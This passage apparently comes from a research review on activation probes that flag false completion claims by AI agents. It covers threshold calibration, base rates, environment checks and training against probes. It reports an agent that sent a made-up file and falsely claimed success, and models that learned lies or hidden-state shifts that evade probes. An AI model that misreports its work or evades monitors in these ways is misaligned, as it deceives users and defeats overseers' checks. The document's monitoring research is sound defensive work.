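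*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) is a good example of how to build the text baseline. Its probe predicts whether an agent is about to reveal a secret. The researchers trained a word-count classifier on the same labelled calls and splits, and masked the secret. A completion study could mask order numbers and file names in the same way.

A probe on the hidden states of another model reading the same transcripts would be a stronger baseline. If it did as well as a probe on the agent's own hidden states, there would be no evidence that the agent's states contain information beyond what is in the text.

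Finally, the researcher sets the threshold using true claims from the agent's own recent runs, because the middle-layer veto fitted on prepared examples failed in live agents. For a 2% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the score that 20 of 1,000 true claims exceed. With only 300 true claims, the threshold for a 1% rate would depend on about three of them.

The researcher must repeat this check when the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for harmful requests, personal data and two other targets on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, did so in only 1% to 3%. The information mostly survived fine-tuning, but its representation shifted. In a follow-up test,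 realigning the new hidden states with the old ones repaired all 111 degraded cases without new labels.

### Base rates and thresholds

Whether a probe's alarms are worth following up depends on how common false claims are. If a share p of claims is false, and the probe catches a share t of false claims and wrongly flags a share f of true ones, then

share of flags that are correct = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

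The table applies the falsification results from *AgentDecept* to 1,000 final claims. It is only an illustration, because the benchmark measured hits per run and false alarms per turn, and neither per claim.

| False-alarm setting | 10% of claims false: correct flags / wrong flags | 1% of claims false: correct flags / wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 / 9 | 2 / 10 |
| 2% | 57 / 18 | 6 / 20 |
| 5% | 100 / 45 | 10 / 50 |

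At the 2% setting, about 76% of flags are correct if one claim in ten is false, but only 22% if one in a hundred is. When false claims are rare, moving from the 2% to the 5% setting would find four more false claims but add 30 wrong flags. That is worthwhile if checking a flag takes a quick database query, but not if a person has to read a long transcript.

Checking every turn makes a false alarm more likely over a run. With a 2% false-alarm rate per turn, an honest run of 50 turns has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of at least one false alarm if errors are independent. Keeping that chance at 2% would require a rate of about 0.04% per turn, which is too low to estimate from a few hundred runs. Errors within a run are probably correlated, so 64% is likely too high, but the calculation is a good reason to check only the messages in which the agent claims to have finished something.

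### Checking the environment directly

Software could check a claimed refund by querying the database instead of using a probe, or by comparing the claim with the log of tool calls. The table shows what each method can't detect.

| Situation | Environment check | Tool log | Probe on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool returns "success", but the database does not change | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
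| The agent claims to have read 80 files but opened 11 | Misses it, since reading changes nothing | Detects it | Might detect it |
| The agent sends a file it made up under the expected name | Misses it if it checks only the name | Detects it if it covers how the file was made | Might detect it |
| The agent claims to have checked a total without using a tool | Misses it | Shows no call, but can't rule out a check in the model's reasoning | Might detect it |

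The case of the made-up file comes from *AgentDecept*. An agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. Another agent told the user about the problem and received a lower task score.

Tool replies can also be misleading. In another task, the user wanted a monthly Amazon Prime subscription. The app's reply labeled the new membership monthly, but a warning listed a yearly charge of $140, and the subscription history showed that the membership was yearly. A check for only the word "monthly" in the reply would have accepted a false claim of success.

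Direct checks also require specifying the intended effect and having access to the system where it should appear. This is easy for a refund in the shop's own database but harder for a message that another company should have received. A probe doesn't need a new specification for each task, but it can detect only what has left a trace in the model's hidden states.

One such blind spot is an agent that has convinced itself its claim is true. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared a version of Mistral 7B that knowingly deceived with another that had rationalised its hostile behaviour. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the knowing deceiver in 96% of cases but the rationalising model in only 21%, below the 33% for the honest base model. The agent that reasoned its way from unfavourable speed measurements to a convenient estimate might be just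 as hard for a probe to catch, though timing the program would reveal the problem immediately.

A language model that reads the whole transcript is a more flexible check than a database query, but it takes more compute. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with such monitors on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of environments, and the best monitors had 0.977 and 0.976. However, the probes used hidden states from a model that had read the system prompt, which presumably contained the hidden instruction. The monitors were given neither that prompt nor the agent's reasoning.

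The methods work best together. If a database query can settle a claim, the query should be used alone, since a probe would only add errors. For other claims, a probe could score each one with little compute and flag a few for a person or a larger model to check.

### Training against a probe

A developer with a working probe may be tempted to train the agent until the probe stops flagging it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies this directly, using a training loss of the form

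loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β × KL

Here z(h) is the probe's score for hidden state h, with positive scores indicating the unwanted behaviour. The KL term, weighted by β, keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests. The first term reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. A model can achieve this by stopping the behaviour, or by continuing it while shifting its hidden states to the other side of the probe's boundary.

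Training the models against fixed probes for harmful content reduced the probe loss to zero, but the models still complied with many harmful requests. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, harmful compliance fell substantially, although many of the new responses were disrupted text.

The same method worked more cleanly for honesty. Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and its answers stayed coherent. Linear probes trained afterwards still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before. But those AUROC figures come from examples like the ones used to train the probes, so they do not show that a new probe would detect the lies the model still told under pressure.

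Another option is to apply the probe to a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text, much as *AgentDecept* replays transcripts. Training can then change the probe's score only by changing the text, not by shifting the trained model's hidden states. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train Gemma-3-12B to correct its own factual errors. With probes also running during use, the full system made 58% fewer false claims. The trained model's unaided answers accounted for only 10 of those percentage points. After 360 steps of training, the reward probes were about as good at identifying successful corrections when applied to the trained model as when applied to the original.

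Freezing the model that the probe reads does not guarantee honesty, however, because the trained model can learn wording that the probe misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) simulated human raters who prefer lies unless a detector warns them. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a true answer 1, and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches 57% of lies, a lie scores 0.29 on average (0.43 × 2 − 0.57), less than a true answer. But the model trained with such a detector lied in 93% of its answers, so it must have found lies that the detector tended to miss.

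With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. It also helped to keep the model close to an honest starting point and to train it on a fixed set of answers instead of its own attempts, which gave it fewer chances to learn what the detector would miss. At the 2% setting, the probe in *AgentDecept* caught 57% of false reports, about the same share as the detector that led a model to lie when used in training. The tasks and training differ too much to predict the same result for this probe, but its detection rate is low enough to be a concern if it were used as a training signal.

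Training can also affect probes that it doesn't target. Jayabahu cites an earlier study in which four models underwent reinforcement learning that did not use deception probes. Afterward, the probes' average AUROC outside their training domain fell to 0.376. As in Jayabahu's own experiment, such a score doesn't prove that the models lost the information.

None of these experiments trained an agent on its completion claims. A developer who did so would need to check some claims against the environment and keep them out of training. If the probe stopped flagging claims while refunds were still missing from the database, the agent would have learned to evade the probe.
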